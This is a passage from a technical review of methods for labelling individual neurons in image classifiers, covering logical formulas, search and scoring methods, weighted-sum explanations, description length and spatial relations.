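La Rosa and Gilpin divide the differences into three categories. Most often, the optimal formula contains other concepts and has a higher IoU (76% of the differences in ResNet, 93% in AlexNet and 73% in DenseNet). Sometimes it has the same concepts but connects them differently, which also raises the IoU. For example, "(table OR sink) AND white" scores 0.036 and "(white AND table) OR sink" scores 0.040. In the remaining cases, which make up 17% of the differences in ResNet and 27% in DenseNet, the connections differ but the IoU is the same. It is odd to count these ties as failures of beam search,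 because IoU is what both searches maximize. Without them, beam search misses the best IoU for about 7% of neurons in ResNet and 28% in DenseNet.

These pairs from the paper's appendix show that a tiny gain in IoU can come with a large change in what a reader would think the neuron detects.

| Neuron | Beam search | IoU | Optimal search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unit 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 |
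| DenseNet-161, unit 22 | attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed | 0.0473 | (wall OR ceiling) AND attic | 0.0537 |
| ResNet-18, unit 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
| ResNet-18, unit 91 | (pasture OR tent) AND NOT sky | 0.0611 | (pasture AND NOT sky) OR tent | 0.0611 |

For unit 56, the beam-search formula suggests a neuron that fires on lamps anywhere, while the optimal formula suggests dining furniture. Beam search presumably dropped the optimal formula partway through. Its first two concepts would have been "table OR chair", which covers furniture in every kind of room and so may have scored too low to keep. For unit 22, the optimal formula replaces two exclusions with a positive description of the same region, the walls and ceilings of attics. For unit 39, the beam-search formula suggests that the neuron detects bedding, but the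 optimal formula is a list with no obvious theme, for a gain of 0.003.

La Rosa and Gilpin argue that their formulas are as easy to interpret as earlier ones because the structure and maximum length are the same. They did not test this on people, and their examples give some reason for doubt, since formulas of equal length can differ in structure. The appendix lists 27 pairs of optimal and beam-search formulas. In 25 pairs, the optimal formula mixes OR with AND or AND NOT, so a reader has to notice how the concepts are grouped. Only 14 of the beam-search formulas do this. The others are mostly plain lists of alternatives or a concept with restrictions, which may make them easier to read.

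### Exclusions that no image could test

For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The dataset provides some evidence that the dining room restriction applies to flowers, because it contains flowers in dining rooms. It provides none for ball pits, because "ball pit" and "dining room" are both labels for a whole scene and no image has both. A reader of the formula would still think that the neuron responds to ball pits except in dining rooms.

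The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers the same pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin call part of the first formula "unverified" and regard the second as correct. The second is less misleading, because it excludes dining rooms only for flowers, where there is evidence for the exclusion. But it still goes beyond the data by implying that the neuron would fire on a ball pit in a dining room, which could only be tested with an image of that scene.

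The same thing can happen whenever two concepts never occur together. If no pixel is both A and C, then "(A OR B) AND NOT C" and "A OR (B AND NOT C)" have the same mask and therefore the same IoU, so even an exhaustive search can't use the score to choose between them. It would be easy to count the pixels each exclusion removes from each term of the OR and warn the reader when the count is zero.

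Some of these untested exclusions are harmless. In the formulas for unit 91, it makes no difference whether "AND NOT sky" applies to tents, since the part of a picture that shows a tent doesn't show sky. The ball pit is a problem because a dining room can contain a ball pit.

### Weaker activations

The formulas so far describe only a neuron's strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided a neuron's activations into five ranges using k-means, a standard method for grouping similar values, and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. With more than five ranges, the labels mostly repeated.

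Five searches per neuron would have been slow, so they also made the search faster. They estimated IoU from the sizes of the concepts in each image and boxes drawn around them, which cut the number of formulas scored exactly from about 40,000 to 129 per neuron. The time per neuron fell from over an hour to less than two minutes.

The table gives their scores for ResNet-18 on ADE20K. Range 1 is the weakest. The third column shows how often the search returned what they call a default label, which is typically a union of colours like those the search finds for untrained networks. The last two columns come from a later experiment on human and automatic annotations.

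| Range | Mean IoU | Default labels | IoU with human masks | IoU with automatic masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 93% | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.102 | 0.130 (probably an error) |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0% | 0.070 | 0.079 |

IoU is highest where the formulas are least informative. In the weakest range, a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey" covers a large part of nearly every image, so it overlaps heavily with activations that occur nearly everywhere. The average IoU over the five ranges is 0.15, against 0.08 for ordinary three-concept formulas, but this comparison means little because the weakest ranges account for most of the difference. La Rosa and colleagues make this point and recommend considering several measures together.

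Default labels seem to occur in whichever range contains activations near zero. ResNet-18 sets negative activations to zero, so its values near zero are in the weakest range. The layer studied in DenseNet-161 allows negative activations, so its values near zero are in the middle range, range 3. Default labels made up 95% of the labels for that range, but only 5% at each extreme.

For strong activations, the wider range raises IoU only slightly, from 0.08 for the usual top 0.5% to 0.09 for range 5. The formulas for range 5 cover 22% of the pixels whose activations fall in that range, and the ordinary formulas cover 15% of the pixels on which the neuron fires. Most of a neuron's strong responses are therefore outside the area its formula describes.

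### Replacing the annotators

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, also by La Rosa and Gilpin, uses a segmentation model called CAT-Seg instead of human annotators to mark the concepts. The user's lists of concepts can cover different levels of detail, such as objects, parts and colours, and a formula can combine concepts from several lists.

The paper compares the two kinds of mask by describing all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 twice on ADE20K, first with the dataset's human annotations and then with CAT-Seg masks for the same concepts. The last two columns of the table show that the scores are close, slightly lower for weak activations and slightly higher for strong ones. The paper's range 3 results are identical to its range 2 results on all three measures, which looks like a copying error.

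Each formula is scored against the masks used to find it, so the two columns measure agreement with different masks. The higher scores for strong activations therefore do not show that the formulas are more accurate. If CAT-Seg wrongly labels a certain texture as grass and the neuron also activates on that texture, "grass" will score higher against the automatic masks than it would against careful human annotation.

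Adding a concept can also change the meaning of the others, because the segmentation model assigns each pixel to the most likely concept within each list. If a user adds "shop window" to a list that already contains "window", some pixels will probably move from "window" to "shop window". The word "window" in a formula may therefore refer to different pixels for two users with different lists. A larger vocabulary normally can't lower the best attainable IoU, but this is guaranteed only if the old masks don't change.

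### Scoring by ranking

INVERT, the whole-image method from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, reduces each neuron's activations to one number per image, usually the average, and scores a formula by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which requires no threshold for firing. If every image for which the formula is true is paired with every image for which it is false, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the neuron is more active on the image for which the formula is true. The AUC is 1 if this holds for every pair, and about 0.5 if the neuron's activation is unrelated to the formula.

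AUC does not depend on how many images a formula covers. A formula that is true of 50 images can have a perfect score even if the neuron is also fairly active on thousands of others. In unrestricted searches, a single narrow class usually scored best. The paper therefore adds a minimum share of the dataset that a formula must cover, and compares the results on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

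For neuron 88 in ResNet-18, the narrowest of three formulas was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the images and has an AUC of 0.96. With a higher minimum coverage, the search returned a formula for recreational vehicles and trucks other than pickups, which covers 0.7% and has an AUC of 0.92. An even higher minimum produced a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which covers 1.6% and has an AUC of 0.82.

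All three formulas have three concepts and differ in how general they are, though the paper calls this a tradeoff between simplicity and precision. Choosing the formula with the highest score would rule out the middle one, which may well be the most useful to a reader because "trucks, but not pickups" is easy to remember and loses only 0.04 in AUC.

INVERT also includes a significance test. AUC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group of numbers tends to be larger than another. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels had p-values below 0.005. However, the test assumes that the concept was chosen before looking at the activations, and INVERT uses the activations to pick the best of many concepts. Its ImageNet vocabulary has 1,473 concepts, so about 74 would be expected to pass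 at the usual 0.05 level even if a neuron responded at random.

A low p-value for the winning formula is therefore weak evidence by itself. A high AUC score can be more convincing. Neuron 88's score of 0.96 on about 150 images is about 19 standard deviations above 0.5, which would remain significant after any reasonable correction for the number of candidates.

Methods can also be checked without p-values by testing whether they name the right class for a classifier's output neurons, since each one stands for a known class. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* reports that, on three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named the right class for 73% to 87% of output neurons, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. On two segmentation models, for which object outlines were available, both methods were right at least 95% of the time. This is good evidence that AUC works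 for neurons with one clear meaning, but it doesn't test formulas with several concepts.

### Fresh data

In their main experiments, all these studies use the same images to choose a formula and to score it. Both La Rosa and colleagues and La Rosa and Gilpin repeated their work on other datasets, but they ran a new search each time. This shows that the method works on other datasets, but not that a given formula does. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the dataset and that they have not solved this problem.

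The omission matters most for the optimal search, because a more thorough search is also more likely to find formulas that fit by luck. The optimal search raises IoU in ResNet by only 0.004 on average. Under the worst-case bound of Yan and colleagues, guaranteeing that IoU on the probing dataset is within 0.004 of its true value would take about 850,000 independent examples, though the real uncertainty is probably much smaller. Testing on held-out images would be an easy way to check whether the optimal formulas keep their small advantage.

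*CoSy* tests finished descriptions on new images. It gives the description to an image generator and compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. For the output neurons of ResNet-18, whose correct labels are known, the correct label had an average AUC of 0.98 and a random label 0.47. Existing labelling methods tested this way differed greatly in the quality of their descriptions, which were worse in lower layers.

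This tests whether a neuron responds to what its description covers, but not whether it stays inactive for what the description excludes. A prompt based on "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" would produce images of ball pits and flowers outside dining rooms. Testing the exclusion would require a prompt for a ball pit in a dining room.

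## Counting, thresholds and weighted sums

Every formula so far has used OR, AND and AND NOT, and these operators are awkward for some simple rules. Suppose a neuron fires whenever an image shows at least three of five things: a sink, a stove, a refrigerator, a kettle and a cupboard. Most people would understand that sentence at once, but a formula using these operators would need to be much longer to express the same rule.

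### At least three of five

The obvious formula lists every way of picking three things from the five: "(sink AND stove AND refrigerator) OR (sink AND stove AND kettle) OR ...". There are ten ways, so the formula has ten conjunctions of three concepts each, or 30 concept occurrences. None of the ten can go, because the formula would then be false of an image that shows exactly those three things. For "at least k of n concepts", the number of conjunctions is

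C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!),

and each contains k concepts. "At least five of nine" takes 126 conjunctions, and "at least ten of 20" takes 184,756. An operator that counts, as in AtLeast3(sink, stove, refrigerator, kettle, cupboard), names each concept once. It adds succinctness but no expressiveness.

Nesting the brackets reduces the 30 occurrences to 15. The nested formula splits the five concepts into a pair and a trio, and accepts all of the trio, or two of the trio with one of the pair, or one of the trio with both of the pair. A reader would probably find this formula harder to recognize as a counting rule than the plain list.

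Mu and Andreas's beam search could not find either version, because no single concept is enough to determine whether at least three of five are present. It cannot find "(dog AND face) OR (cat AND body)" for the same reason.

Counting rules also become long in other familiar formats. In *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023) trained a decision tree on data labelled by the rule "at least three of five", and the tree needed 19 questions. A tree can keep a running count only through its branches. After two yeses and two noes, the fifth concept decides the answer, but this situation occurs in six different places in the tree, and each needs its own question. Writing the rule in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses that are each an OR, took 13 clauses with 29 variable occurrences, even with helper variables that a reader would have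 to decode. With the counting operator, the rule has a size of six, made up of five concepts and one operator.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the rule to make this point, so it doesn't show that counting is useful in practice. They also tried single-operator rules on a standard breast cancer dataset, fixing the number of conditions in each rule. OR and AND rules became much less accurate as that number grew, since each extra condition makes an OR easier to satisfy and an AND harder. Rules with an adjustable count stayed more accurate over most of the range, on both training and test data. Rosenberg and colleagues compare these rules to checklists, such as one that requires a patient to have a minimum number of the listed symptoms.

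### From counting to weights

One can write "at least three of five" as a sum. If each concept is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the rule is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≥ 3.

A weighted sum with a threshold is close to what an artificial neuron computes. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a neuron has five inputs, each 1 if a particular concept is present and 0 if it is absent. With weights of 1 and a constant of −2, its activation is 0 when up to two concepts are present, and 1, 2 or 3 when three, four or five are present. A formula that describes only when the neuron fires would not distinguish three concepts from five.

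The comparison is limited because the inputs of a neuron deep in a network are activations of other neurons, which rarely correspond cleanly to yes-or-no concepts. Still, it suggests that a language with weights might describe some neurons more briefly than one without them.

Negative weights can act as NOT. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that a neuron with a positive connection from one concept and a negative connection from another can compute "the first AND NOT the second". They also point out that AND NOT in the formulas of Mu and Andreas is weaker, because it records only that the neuron's mask and the concept don't overlap. Blue may suppress the neuron for water that isn't blue, or the neuron may just not respond to blue. To tell which, one has to add the concept to an input and see whether the activation falls.

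### Linear explanations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, replaced logical operators with weighted sums of concepts, such as "w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet". Their main reason was that a neuron's weaker activations matter too. They switched off neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and measured how much the model's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. Each image in the top 0.2% had about eight times the average effect, but there were few such images.

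The method first estimates how likely each concept is to be present in each image, using either the dataset's labels or SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. A regression then finds weights that predict the neuron's activation from the concepts, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This still leaves too many concepts to read, so a greedy search builds a shorter list. At each step, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and keeps the one that helps most. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if the next one would raise the correlation with the real activation by less than 0.02. The method then refits the weights for the chosen concepts. It takes about four seconds per neuron.

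To score a description, Oikarinen and Weng used a different SigLIP model to estimate which of its concepts are present in each of 10,000 ImageNet images not used in the fitting. The weighted sum of these estimates is the predicted activation, which they correlated with the real activation. Correlation also passed both of the tests that Oikarinen and colleagues later devised. A second score measures how the network's loss changes when the predicted activation replaces the real one. It is 1 if the loss stays the same on every image and 0 if the prediction does no better than the neuron's average activation.

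The table gives the averages for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. MILAN is a network trained to write phrases about a neuron's top images, and CLIP-Dissect uses an image-text model to choose a concept.

| Description | Average number of concepts | Correlation | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 1 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | one phrase | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 | 0.022 |
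| Weighted sum, dataset labels | 4.4 | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums predict much better than the single descriptions, but still not well. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in activation, and the replacement score is much closer to 0 than to 1. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the difficulty lies in the neurons, which may have no simple description, but that the descriptions and the scoring model may also be at fault. Results vary by network, from a correlation of 0.50 with about six concepts per neuron in VGG-16 to 0.22 with an average of 1.5 concepts in a large vision transformer.

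Some of SigLIP's lead comes from using one SigLIP model to check another. With a CLIP model as the checker, SigLIP's correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while the correlation for label-based sums fell less, from 0.29 to 0.25. Both remained ahead of CLIP-Dissect, which scored 0.17.

This comparison included no logical formulas. It shows that several weighted concepts predict better than one description, but leaves open whether a weighted sum predicts better than a formula of the same length. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) provides a way to score both on the same scale. It uses probabilistic logic to turn a formula into a predicted activation, combining the concepts' probabilities according to the formula's operators. For the five-range descriptions of La Rosa and colleagues, it predicts the middle of the range whose formula holds.

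*DUNE* (2026), which studies neurons with several unrelated meanings, also uses the scoring method, but without the long lists. It selects one concept and one fitted weight for each unit and measures the correlation on held-out images.

### What a reader must do with the weights

One of the label-based descriptions in the appendix of Oikarinen and Weng reads

2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47.

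A reader can work out that the weighted sum predicts 2.92 for a lobster, 1.77 for a clarinet and 0.47 for a picture with neither. The formula "crustacean OR wind instrument" would treat the lobster and the clarinet alike. The weighted sum also reveals a role that the older methods missed. CLIP-Dissect labelled the neuron "lobster", and Network Dissection labelled it "hand".

The description predicts an activation of at most 4.22, for a picture with both concepts, but the neuron's strongest activations are above 5.9. A weighted sum fits the typical response to each concept, so it can miss what makes the neuron respond more strongly to one lobster picture than to others.

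The SigLIP description of the same neuron is

4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44.

Crustaceans and wind instruments have similar weights, but a lobster is both seafood and a crustacean, so its two weights add up to 7.83, more than twice the weight of an instrument. A concept's weight therefore means little until the reader has checked which of the other concepts tend to occur with it. Weights also aren't comparable between the two descriptions, because SigLIP and the dataset labels assign different probabilities to the same concepts.

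Weighted sums also can't represent some combinations of concepts exactly. If a neuron's activation is 1 when two concepts occur together and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting sum predicts 0.75 for both concepts, 0.25 for either alone and −0.25 for neither. A cut-off at 0.5 would recover the AND. If the neuron instead fires on exactly one of the two concepts, the best sum predicts 0.5 every time, and no cut-off on any weighted sum can separate the cases, whereas a logical formula can express both rules exactly.

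Oikarinen and Weng prefer weighted sums because sums are faster to find and don't reduce activations to a yes or no. They also object that five three-concept formulas, one for each activation range, are hard to understand because the 15 concepts interact in complicated ways. That seems fair, but the concepts in a sum also interact, as in the lobster example.

Linear explanations also handle inhibition poorly. Hesse and colleagues note that they use activations after the nonlinearity has replaced negative values with zero, so a concept that suppresses the neuron may look the same as one that has no effect. The greedy search makes this worse by trying concepts with the highest weights first, so a concept with a negative weight would rarely get into the list.

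### Description length in bits

A formula of ten concepts, a counting rule and a list of weights need a common unit before one can compare their lengths. Information theory offers the bit, the information in one yes-or-no choice. Choosing one concept out of 1,105 takes log₂ 1,105 ≈ 10.1 bits, and choosing one of three connectives takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6. A formula of ten concepts and nine connectives, built from left to right, therefore costs

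10 × 10.1 + 9 × 1.6 ≈ 115 bits.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other descriptions, with the format and the number of concepts known in advance.

| Description | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| A single label | 10 |
| A formula of three concepts | 33 |
| "At least three of five" with a counting operator | 53 |
| Five concepts with weights, and a constant | 110 |
| A formula of ten concepts | 115 |
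| "At least three of five" as ten conjunctions, names alone | 303 |

Specifying a weight to three digits takes about ten bits, as many as adding another concept. A list of five weighted concepts is therefore about as long in bits as a ten-concept formula, although it looks half as long.

The figures depend on the code, so comparisons are fair only if both languages use a sensible one. For example, the ten conjunctions would take about 120 bits in a code that named the five kitchen objects once and then referred to them by number.

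Bits can also measure fit. The minimum description length principle adds the bits needed to state a description to the bits needed to correct its mistakes, and selects the description with the lowest total. For unit 29 in Mu and Andreas, the ten-concept formula takes 105 more bits to state than "house" and raises IoU from 0.088 to 0.093. Identifying one wrong pixel among a million takes about 20 bits, so the longer formula has the lower total once it gets six more pixels right. On a large probing dataset, the longer formula would almost always have the lower total, however little it helped a reader.

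*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) defines the best explanation as the least complex one that meets a standard of faithfulness set by the user, instead of adding complexity and unfaithfulness into a single score. Its framework covers ways of dividing a whole network into parts, and describing single neurons is a simple case.

Representation complexity is the amount of information needed to write down the parts of a model and their connections, which a computer can measure. Interpretation complexity is the effort of relating those parts to concepts that a person already has, so it depends on the person. Rewriting a model more compactly improves the explanation only if it reduces representation complexity by more than it increases interpretation complexity. For the kitchen neuron, the counting operator saves about 250 bits and requires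 the reader to understand "at least three of", which is surely worthwhile. An operator meaning "an odd number of" may save just as many bits, but the result is harder to apply to a picture because overlooking a single object changes the answer.

A formula's length in bits leaves out most of what makes it readable. "Sink OR bathtub OR toilet" and "operating room OR castle OR bathroom" both take 33 bits, but only the first has an obvious theme. "Leporid", an ImageNet category, takes as many bits as "dog". A code could give shorter names to related or familiar concepts, but someone would first have to find out which concepts people regard that way. Gauderis and colleagues also concede that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power.

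### How hard it is to find a short formula

Even when length is well defined, finding the shortest formula can be very hard. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two tasks. The general task is to find the shortest formula equivalent to a given one. The special task is to explain a given formula's truth value on a single input by finding the shortest formula that has the same value on that input and, wherever it has that value, guarantees that the original formula does too.

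They illustrate the special task by asking why x⁵ − 2x⁴ − x³ − 5x² − 2x − 3 is positive when x = 4. The answer is that x − 3 is positive, since the polynomial is the product of x − 3 and two factors that are always positive. This answers the question without determining the polynomial's size.

For propositional logic, Jaakkola and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an explanation of at most a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ is to decide whether some choice passes a quick check in every possible case. Here the choice is a short formula, and the cases are all combinations of truth values. "Complete" means that no problem in the class is harder. For the better-known class NP, the choice has to pass only one quick check, and most researchers believe that this class is easier. The special task is NP-complete, which is still hard in the worst case, if the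 given formula is in CNF and only "true" results need explaining.

These results don't apply directly to searches for neuron formulas, because such a search compares each candidate with the neuron on a fixed set of images. That comparison takes one pass through the data, so deciding whether a short formula reaches a given IoU is in NP. The harder class is relevant to guarantees that cover every combination of concepts, including those that no image in the dataset shows, such as a ball pit in a dining room. Both results also concern the worst case. In tests on chessboard and graph puzzles, Jaakkola and colleagues found compact explanations, but the time needed grew exponentially with puzzle size. Explaining why an arrangement failed took longer than explaining why one succeeded.

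### Short reasons for yes and for no

The individual verdicts of a long formula may still have short reasons. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) calls a rule interpretable only if every verdict, yes or no, follows from at most k facts about the input, for some small k. A DNF, or disjunctive normal form, is an OR of conjunctions, like the ten-part kitchen formula. A single true conjunction makes the whole formula true, so any "yes" has a reason no longer than one conjunction, but a "no" may need a much longer reason. A rule meets the definition exactly when both it and its negation can be written as DNFs with at most k conditions per conjunction.

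The rule "at least three of five" passes with k = 3, because three present objects are enough to explain a yes and three absent objects are enough to explain a no. A decision tree for the same rule may have to test all five. Cooper and colleagues also prove that a rule with reasons of at most k facts never needs more than kᵏ conjunctions, or 27 for k = 3, however many concepts there are to choose from.

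Other short descriptions fail this standard. For an OR of ten concepts, explaining a yes takes one present concept, but explaining a no takes all ten absent ones. "At least three of 20" is short when written with a counting operator, but explaining a no takes 18 absent concepts. Cooper and colleagues note that linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, may also need explanations whose length grows in proportion to the number of features. They propose nested k-DNFs, a new family of rules that always meets the standard, and report that these rules are competitive with decision trees on several datasets.

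Explanations of why a neuron's formula is false matter because a neuron is silent on most inputs. They may be shorter in practice than the theory suggests, since Cooper and colleagues allow every combination of features, including ones that never occur. Scene labels, for example, exclude one another, so if a neuron's formula is an OR of ten scenes other than kitchen, the single label "kitchen" explains why the formula is false.

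## Spatial relations between parts of an image

Formulas with AND, OR and NOT can't accurately describe a neuron that fires on a red block only when the block is on top of a blue one. This is true whether the formulas apply to pixels or to whole images, because a picture of the red block on the blue block has the same labels as a picture of the two side by side.

Adding labels such as "red block on top" to the vocabulary would require a separate label for every arrangement of every pair of objects. Extending the language so that a description can refer to where things are avoids this.

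### Connectives for nearness

Harth (2022), in *Understanding Individual Neurons of ResNet Through Improved Compositional Formulas*, added three connectives to Mu and Andreas's language and applied the extended language to the same kind of network, a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Some of the network's neurons seemed to fire on one concept only when a second was also present.

Each neuron in the last hidden layer has a 7 × 7 grid of activations per image. Harth shrank the annotations to match this grid instead of enlarging the grid, because the new connectives would have taken too long to compute at the larger size. A cell counts as "chair" if at least 100 of its 256 pixels have that label. The formulas in the table are illustrations.

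| Connective | A cell is covered if | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A WITH B | A is true of it, and B is true of some cell in the same image | chair WITH table: chairs in any picture that shows a table |
| A CLOSE TO B | A is true of it, and B is true of some cell at most about two cells away | chair CLOSE TO table: the parts of chairs that are near a table |
| EXPAND(A), or A-X | A is true of it, or of at least three of the cells around it | chair-X: chairs and a narrow margin around them |

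For CLOSE TO, the neighbourhood N(c) of a cell c is the 5 × 5 square around it without the corners, which makes 21 cells. The definition is

(A CLOSE TO B)(c) = A(c) AND (B(d) for at least one cell d in N(c)).

WITH has the same definition, except that d can be any of the 49 cells. A symmetrical version, "A CLOSE B", covers the parts of A near B and the parts of B near A. Harth counts it as a formula of length two and doesn't count EXPAND towards the length.

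WITH and CLOSE TO make the language more expressive by letting it distinguish between cells with identical labels. For example, two cells may both show a chair, but only one may be near a table. "Near" is loose here, however, since it covers 21 cells, or 43% of the image.

The connectives also don't distinguish between directions. Rotating an image's labels by 90 degrees rotates the mask of every formula with them. Rotating the picture of the stacked blocks puts the blocks side by side, so a formula that covers the red block in one picture also covers it in the other. These formulas still can't accurately describe the neuron from the opening example.

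### The gain in fit

Harth compared the two languages at lengths of three and ten concepts. The extended language scored higher on average at both, though Harth still calls the accuracy poor. Some gain was to be expected, because the extended language contains the original one.

The new connectives also changed which concepts the search selected. In three-concept formulas chosen by IoU, labels for a whole scene, such as "highway", made up 58% of the concepts in the old language and 42% with the new connectives. Scene labels cover whole images, but neurons whose formulas contained three of them fired on small parts of images, much like neurons whose formulas contained none. The search apparently selected these labels because they raised IoU.

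To discourage them, Harth proposed a second measure, ImRoU, which subtracts most of the overlap expected by chance within each image. Suppose a neuron fires on 14 of an image's 49 cells, a formula covers 21, and they share seven. If the formula's 21 cells were placed at random, the expected overlap would be 14 × 21 / 49 = 6. Harth subtracts three quarters of this, so the image contributes 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 to the numerator instead of 7. The measure sums these contributions over all images, divides by the size of the union, and rescales the result so that the neuron's best possible score is 1. When the search maximized this measure, the share of scene labels fell to 14% in the old language and 8% in the new one, but the average score in the new language was only 0.089.

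### What two people noticed

The poor fit could mean that the language lacks the right connectives or that the dataset lacks the right concepts. To find out which, Harth asked two people to do the algorithm's task for two neurons each. For each neuron, they studied its activations on many images for 40 minutes and then marked where it would fire on 60 new ones. They used only images on which the neuron was active somewhere. For one of the two neurons, they could also see the mask of the algorithm's formula, but not the formula itself.

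The participants beat the algorithm on all four neurons, by about 27% on average. Seeing the algorithm's masks did not help them. Their descriptions gave evidence of both problems, sometimes for the same neuron. One participant thought neuron 69 responded to "the front left pocket of a pool table", which a LEFT OF connective could help to express, and to rectangles on the front of things, for which the dataset has no label.

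Neuron 353 looked like an ideal case for CLOSE TO. The participant who studied it first thought it responded to tables and chairs, then noticed that it responded only to areas within reach of a surface. A chair by itself might not activate it, and on a couch or bed only the side next to a table did. However, the only new connective in the algorithm's formula for it was EXPAND. Harth points out that the distance between cells is distance in the picture, not in the room, so a table far behind a chair can be in the neighbouring cell.

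The study had only two participants and four neurons, too few to confirm an explanation. Later work on single neurons has mostly improved the search and the vocabulary, and La Rosa and Gilpin's formulas are still purely propositional.

### From activations to facts

Work on learning logical rules has gone further with directions such as "above" and "left of". However, these rules use concepts found inside the network to describe when a whole classifier gives a certain output, rather than when one neuron fires.

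*Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) uses the example of a tower and a bungalow to motivate describing spatial relations. Highlighting a building's windows can't explain why a model classifies it as a tower, because a bungalow has windows too. The difference is that a tower's windows are above one another, while a bungalow's are side by side.

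They made artificial faces by removing the eyes, nose and mouth from photographs and pasting in features from other faces, either in the correct places or mixed up. Both kinds of face contain the same parts, so a list of parts can't distinguish them. They trained three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, to recognize the correct faces, and each was right on more than 99% of test pictures.

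The first step in explaining such a classifier is to locate the concepts. For each of the concepts "nose", "mouth" and "eyes", Rabold and colleagues trained 15 simple linear models and averaged them, because single runs gave unstable results. Each model predicts whether the concept is present at one position in a layer, using the activations of all the layer's neurons around that position. Applying the averaged model to every position yields a mask for the concept.

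Next, they reduced each mask to a point. They kept the largest connected area and used the center of its bounding box as the part's position. For the eyes, they kept the two largest areas.

They then computed relations from these points. Part A is top_of part B if A is higher and the horizontal offset between them is at most twice the vertical one. The other directions are defined similarly, and more than one can hold at once. For example, an eye 30 pixels to the left of the nose and 20 pixels above it is both left_of and top_of the nose. Each picture is now a list of facts such as contains(picture7, p1), isa(p1, nose) and top_of(p1, p2). Anything not on the list counts as false.

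The last step is inductive logic programming (ILP), which searches for rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones. The examples were 100 pictures, 50 from each predicted class, chosen because the classifier's confidence was lowest on them. Pictures counted as positive or negative according to the classifier's prediction, even when it was wrong. The ILP program, Aleph, picks a positive example and writes the most specific rule that covers it, using every fact about the example as a condition. It then looks for a more general rule that keeps only some of these conditions, removes the examples that rule covers, and repeats the process with a remaining positive example.

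### A learned rule

For VGG16, Aleph found the rule

face(F) ← contains(F, A), isa(A, nose), contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), top_of(A, B), contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).

F, A, B and C are variables. The classifier should label a picture a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some third part above the nose. The variable A, which stands for the nose, occurs in both top_of conditions, so the same nose must be above the mouth and below the third part. The rule doesn't specify what the third part is, but it can only be an eye.

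Rabold and colleagues compared each rule's output with the network's on 1,998 pictures, including the 100 from which Aleph had learned the rule.

| Network | What the rule requires | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | nose above mouth, another part above the nose | 99.60% | 8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | the same | 99.75% | 5 |
| AlexNet | a nose, a mouth, and another part that is above both and to the left of the nose | 99.05% | 19 |

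The agreement is high for such short rules, but it is limited evidence about how the networks reach their answers. Any correct definition of a correct face in this dataset would agree with a network that is right more than 99% of the time, however that network works. The rule for VGG16 is such a definition, because the pasted features always occupy the same four places: two at the top, one in the middle and one at the bottom. If the nose has one part above it and the mouth below it, the nose must be in the middle and the mouth at the bottom, so the eyes must be at the top.

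The dataset gives better evidence that the networks respond to how parts are arranged. The networks distinguish pictures that contain the same parts in different places, which they could hardly do from the parts alone. The rule adds a readable summary of which pictures the networks accept.

### Neurons as the vocabulary

CoReX, a later method by some of the same researchers, doesn't need named concepts. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, treat each neuron in the last convolutional layer as a concept. For each picture, they trace the classifier's output back through the network to find how much each neuron contributed and from which region. They draw a polygon around each region, compute relations between the polygons and pass the resulting facts to Aleph.

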